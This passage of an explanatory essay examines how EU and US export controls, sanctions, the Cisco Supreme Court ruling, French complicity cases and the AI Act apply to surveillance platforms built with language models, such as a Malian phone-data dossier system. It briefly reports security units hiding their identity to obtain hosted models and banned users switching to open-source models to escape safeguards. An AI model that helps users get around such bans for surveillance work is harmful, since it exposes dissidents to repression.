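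The regulation also has a "catch-all" rule for surveillance products that aren't on the list. A national authority can require a licence by telling the exporter that a product may be intended for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must notify the authority, which then decides whether the export needs a licence. The exporter must investigate the customer, but it has to notify the authority only if it has "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse, rather than knowledge of a theoretical risk.

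A supplier with millions of customers will rarely have that knowledge about one of them before it opens an investigation, and by then it can close the account. The catch-all rule is much better suited to a company negotiating a large contract with an interior ministry.

Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in October 2024 that authorities had made limited use of the rule, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it. They added that the surveillance tools on the EU's list are really "single-use" technologies, designed for police and intelligence agencies. The exemption for repurposed technology is deliberate, since governments had avoided listing tools with ordinary civilian uses for fear of disrupting the legitimate trade in cybersecurity products.

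### How often do regulators refuse?

In 2024, EU governments received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. Of these applications, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems. The governments approved 293 applications and refused 13, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The refusals were about 4% of those decided, down from nearly 6% in 2023.

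Companies may not apply for licences they expect to be refused, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that the controls are useless. But some of the approvals are hard to defend. Human Rights Watch found that Poland had licensed surveillance exports to Rwanda and that Bulgaria had licensed them to Azerbaijan. Its report *Bulgaria Licensed Surveillance Exports to Rights Violators* (2026) dates the Bulgarian licences to between 2018 and 2023. Governments can approve such exports partly because the regulation requires them only to "consider" the destination's human rights record.

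The Commission's public figures don't show such cases. Human Rights Watch had to send freedom of information requests to all 27 member states, and many withheld data on grounds such as trade secrets or national security. Human Rights Watch wants the EU to publish the exporter, the end user, the value and the reason for each decision.

The EU may change the rules. The Commission began an overall evaluation of the regulation in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts* (2026). A public consultation ran until 15 October, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the September update to the control list added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits. These additions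 matter to anyone training a large model, but sorting political posts requires only a laptop.

### Applying the rules to Mali's platform

If a company in Lyon had built Lakana 360 and shipped it to Bamako, the platform would easily meet the EU's definition. Its main purpose is surveillance, the people monitored don't know about it, and it analyses data from telephone networks.

Lakana 360 might also be on the control list already, under "communication monitoring software". This entry covers police software that searches intercepted communications by hard selectors, such as phone numbers, and then maps people's contacts or tracks their movements. Lakana 360 produces a dossier from any phone number. But the guidelines describe the entry as covering data from *targeted* interception, and Lakana 360 collects data on everyone. It would be perverse if mass surveillance escaped a control that applied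 to tapping named suspects. The catch-all rule could fill the gap, and Mali's record of abducting opposition figures would be an obvious warning sign for the exporter.

None of this happened, because the platform never had to leave Mali. The laws have to apply to its ingredients instead:

- **The consultant's labour.** Someone working in Bamako for a Malian agency exports nothing.
- **Claude.** Anthropic is an American company, so EU export law would not normally apply. If a European company had hosted the model, it would still have been a general-purpose product.
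- **The code Claude wrote.** Software can be a controlled export even when it travels over the internet. It is unclear whether a supplier "exports" surveillance software when its model writes a piece of it for a foreign user, who may never say what the whole program is for.
- **The models that write the dossiers.** If these are open-weight models, anyone could have downloaded them, and export controls generally exempt software that is already public.
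- **The interception equipment.** If Mali imported equipment to capture voice traffic, its seller may have needed a licence. Anthropic doesn't identify a supplier.

The old controls were written for only one of these, the interception equipment. They still apply to collecting data from a phone network, which needs specialised hardware, but not to most of what a language model contributed.

### The American rule on model weights

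For a few months in 2025, the United States had an export rule that applied directly to AI models. On 13 January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned advanced chips. According to the bureau's abstract, the rule also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". A closed-weight model is one whose developer hasn't published its trained parameters. Faegre Drinker (2025), an American law firm, explains that the control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations.

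The rule would have done little for dissidents even if it had survived. It restricted sending model weights abroad, which Anthropic and OpenAI had no wish to do. Someone in another country who uses a hosted model never receives the weights. The rule also exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one, evidently because there was little point in withholding what a foreign government could already download.

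Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that shortly before then, the department's under secretary told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* concluded that the entry on model weights had "effectively been removed". The department promised a replacement, but Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that the department had not said when it would come or what it would contain.

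The American government can still restrict a hosted model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but that order was about hacking, not surveillance.

### Embargoes and blacklists

Embargoes apply regardless of what a product was designed for. Blue Coat's proxies were ordinary commercial devices, but almost any American product needed a licence to go to Syria. In April 2013 the company's Dubai distributor, Computerlinks FZCO, agreed to pay the Commerce Department $2.8 million over shipments of the proxies to Syria. The department alleged that Computerlinks had known where the devices were going and had given Blue Coat false information about the customers.

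The penalty may have made other distributors more careful, but it came about two years after the shipments and didn't remove the devices from Syria. A distributor in a country under no embargo, such as Bahrain, could legally have sold the same devices for the same purpose.

American embargoes also cover services, so they can apply to a hosted model. An American company that knowingly provided Claude or ChatGPT to an Iranian security unit would risk breaking sanctions law. The units Anthropic banned got access by hiding who they were, much as the Syrian buyers had. The EU separately restricts sales of surveillance equipment to particular countries. The Council's guidelines list Belarus, Iran, Syria, Myanmar and Venezuela, but not Mali.

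The Entity List, on which the United States put Sandvine in February 2024, instead restricts exports to named companies and organisations. Anyone who wants to send them American goods, software or technology needs a licence, which the government usually refuses. Sandvine depended on American components to make its products. It got off the list that October by leaving 32 countries, starting to leave another 24, including Egypt, and promising to give 1% of its profits to protecting internet freedom.

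No other legal measure changed a supplier's behaviour as much. It worked because Sandvine needed American technology and could survive on sales to democracies.

In January 2025 the United States also added Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, to the list. Zhipu went on publishing its models, including the capable GLM 5.3. The listing may have raised the price Zhipu pays for chips, but it didn't stop anyone from downloading the models.

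Adding a security agency to the list would also have limited effect. The department has generally treated the remote use of software as a service rather than an export, so the listing might not cover the agency's use of a hosted model.

### Cisco and the closing of American courts

Members of Falun Gong sued the American company Cisco in 2011 over China's Golden Shield police programme. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*, the 13 plaintiffs said Cisco had worked closely with China on a system that officials used to identify, arrest and torture believers. Cisco denied wrongdoing and said it didn't customise its products to aid repression.

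This was a stronger case against a supplier than most of those involving filters. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong*, describes a 2008 presentation in which Cisco said its products could identify more than 90% of Falun Gong material on the web. In other presentations, Cisco called such material a "threat". If these descriptions are accurate, they suggest that Cisco was advertising its equipment for the use the plaintiffs complained of.

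On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco, so no jury will weigh that evidence in this case. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, an 18th-century law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over some violations of international law, and the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. According to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*, the ruling means that neither law lets victims sue a company for aiding someone else's abuses.

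The court also said that judges may not recognise new kinds of claim under the older statute. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* notes that this leaves only three. These 18th-century claims cover piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct, so they are no use to a dissident. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision shut out "virtually every future litigant" with a claim under the statute.

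David Scheffer argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* that the Supreme Court could have sent the case back for lower courts to examine the evidence. Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief on the plaintiffs' side.

The ruling protects AI companies as well. If a Uyghur journalist could prove that a Chinese contractor had used an American model to plan harassment, the journalist would still have no claim against the model's supplier under these two statutes. Such a suit would have been difficult even before the ruling, because a company that bans a user on discovering the abuse is in a very different position from one accused of designing a system for it. A company that knowingly sold a customised model to a foreign secret police force would be much closer to what Cisco was accused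 of doing, but the ruling protects it from these suits too.

### The slower French route

In France, victims and rights groups can bring a criminal complaint before an investigating judge even if the prosecutor objects. In the Amesys case, prosecutors decided in March 2012 that there were insufficient grounds for an investigation, but an investigating judge opened one that May, and the Paris Court of Appeal let it continue in January 2013, according to TRIAL International.

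After the appeal court upheld the indictments in 2022, FIDH published a statement saying that surveillance companies could no longer hide behind "alleged ignorance" of what their technology might do. Human Rights Watch reports that as of May 2026 the cases were still going on and the executives denied the charges, so the statement was premature.

French judges also opened an inquiry into whether another company, Qosmos, had supplied surveillance equipment to Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre headline *3 juges français ouvrent une enquêtent pour déterminer si Qosmos a fourni*. Qosmos is the closer comparison for an AI company because it made deep packet inspection technology that other firms built into their own products. Its link to Syria was through an Italian contractor, and the company said it had withdrawn before the system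 was working.

Prosecutors could convict a component maker of complicity only if they showed that it knew what the finished system was for. The supplier of a hosted model is more exposed to this charge than Qosmos was, because it holds a record of its customer's requests. That record might show that an employee understood the project and let it continue. The developer of an open-weight model has no such record and would usually know nothing about the user.

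### AI law and business duties

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned some forms of surveillance, such as building a face recognition database by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet, or using people's biometric data to infer their political opinions. The bans apply to systems sold or used in the EU, and to foreign systems whose output is used there. They don't stop a European company from exporting a banned system for use elsewhere. Amnesty International and other groups campaigned for an export ban but did not get one.

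The bans would also not cover much of what language models do. S2T's platform inferred people's political leanings from what they wrote, and writing isn't biometric data under the Act. European data protection law may restrict such profiling inside the EU, but the Act exempts systems used only for national security.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, apply to every company, whatever it sells, but are not legally binding. Under them, a company that causes or contributes to an abuse should stop and help repair the harm. If its product is only linked to the abuse through a customer, it should use whatever influence it has to prevent or reduce the harm.

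The supplier of a hosted model has plenty of influence, but the developer of an open-weight model has almost none after publication, so any risk assessment has to come before release. The principles don't define how much risk is acceptable for a model that also helps millions of people.

An EU directive on corporate due diligence has made some of these duties binding on large companies. But Human Rights Watch says the revised version covers dual-use products only until the export-licensing stage, and wants the EU to clarify how the directive and the export rules interact.

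### Should governments tighten the controls?

The main argument for tighter controls is that the existing ones fail partly because governments put too little effort into them. Regulators approve nearly every application, and governments hide the details. Better enforcement would not require a new theory of AI. Licences also leave records, and Human Rights Watch learned about Bulgaria's exports from them. Nobody outside the supplier has a similar record of who subscribes to a language model.

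But controls that cover too much can do damage. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to carry out the 2013 Wassenaar changes. Security researchers protested that the wording on intrusion software could require them to get a licence before telling a foreign colleague about a flaw. Wassenaar members added exemptions in 2017, and the US rules took effect only in 2022. Language models have many more legitimate users than intrusion tools, so a badly written rule on them would affect far more people.

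Sanctions can also cut off the people they are meant to help. When protests spread across Iran in September 2022, the US Treasury widened an exemption so that companies could offer Iranians more communication tools, including cloud services. The exemption does not require companies to serve Iranians, and Anthropic's regional rules still exclude them.

Users who lose access to one model can also switch to another. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that the company had seen banned users move to open-source models when its safeguards became too much trouble. Netsweeper and Geedge similarly replaced American and Canadian companies that withdrew, but they had to win contracts and install equipment, while anyone can download a model in an afternoon.

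These objections are strong against licensing general-purpose models according to how police might use them, but much weaker against controls on companies that sell finished surveillance systems to security services. Such companies know their customers, and few ordinary people would miss their products. Governments could add more of these systems to export control lists, refuse more licences and require sellers to disclose which models their systems use. The EU could also ban the export of systems that its AI Act prohibits within the EU.

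Even so, the Malian case shows a limit to such controls. They work by putting pressure on foreign sellers, which a government with one capable consultant and a good coding model may no longer need.
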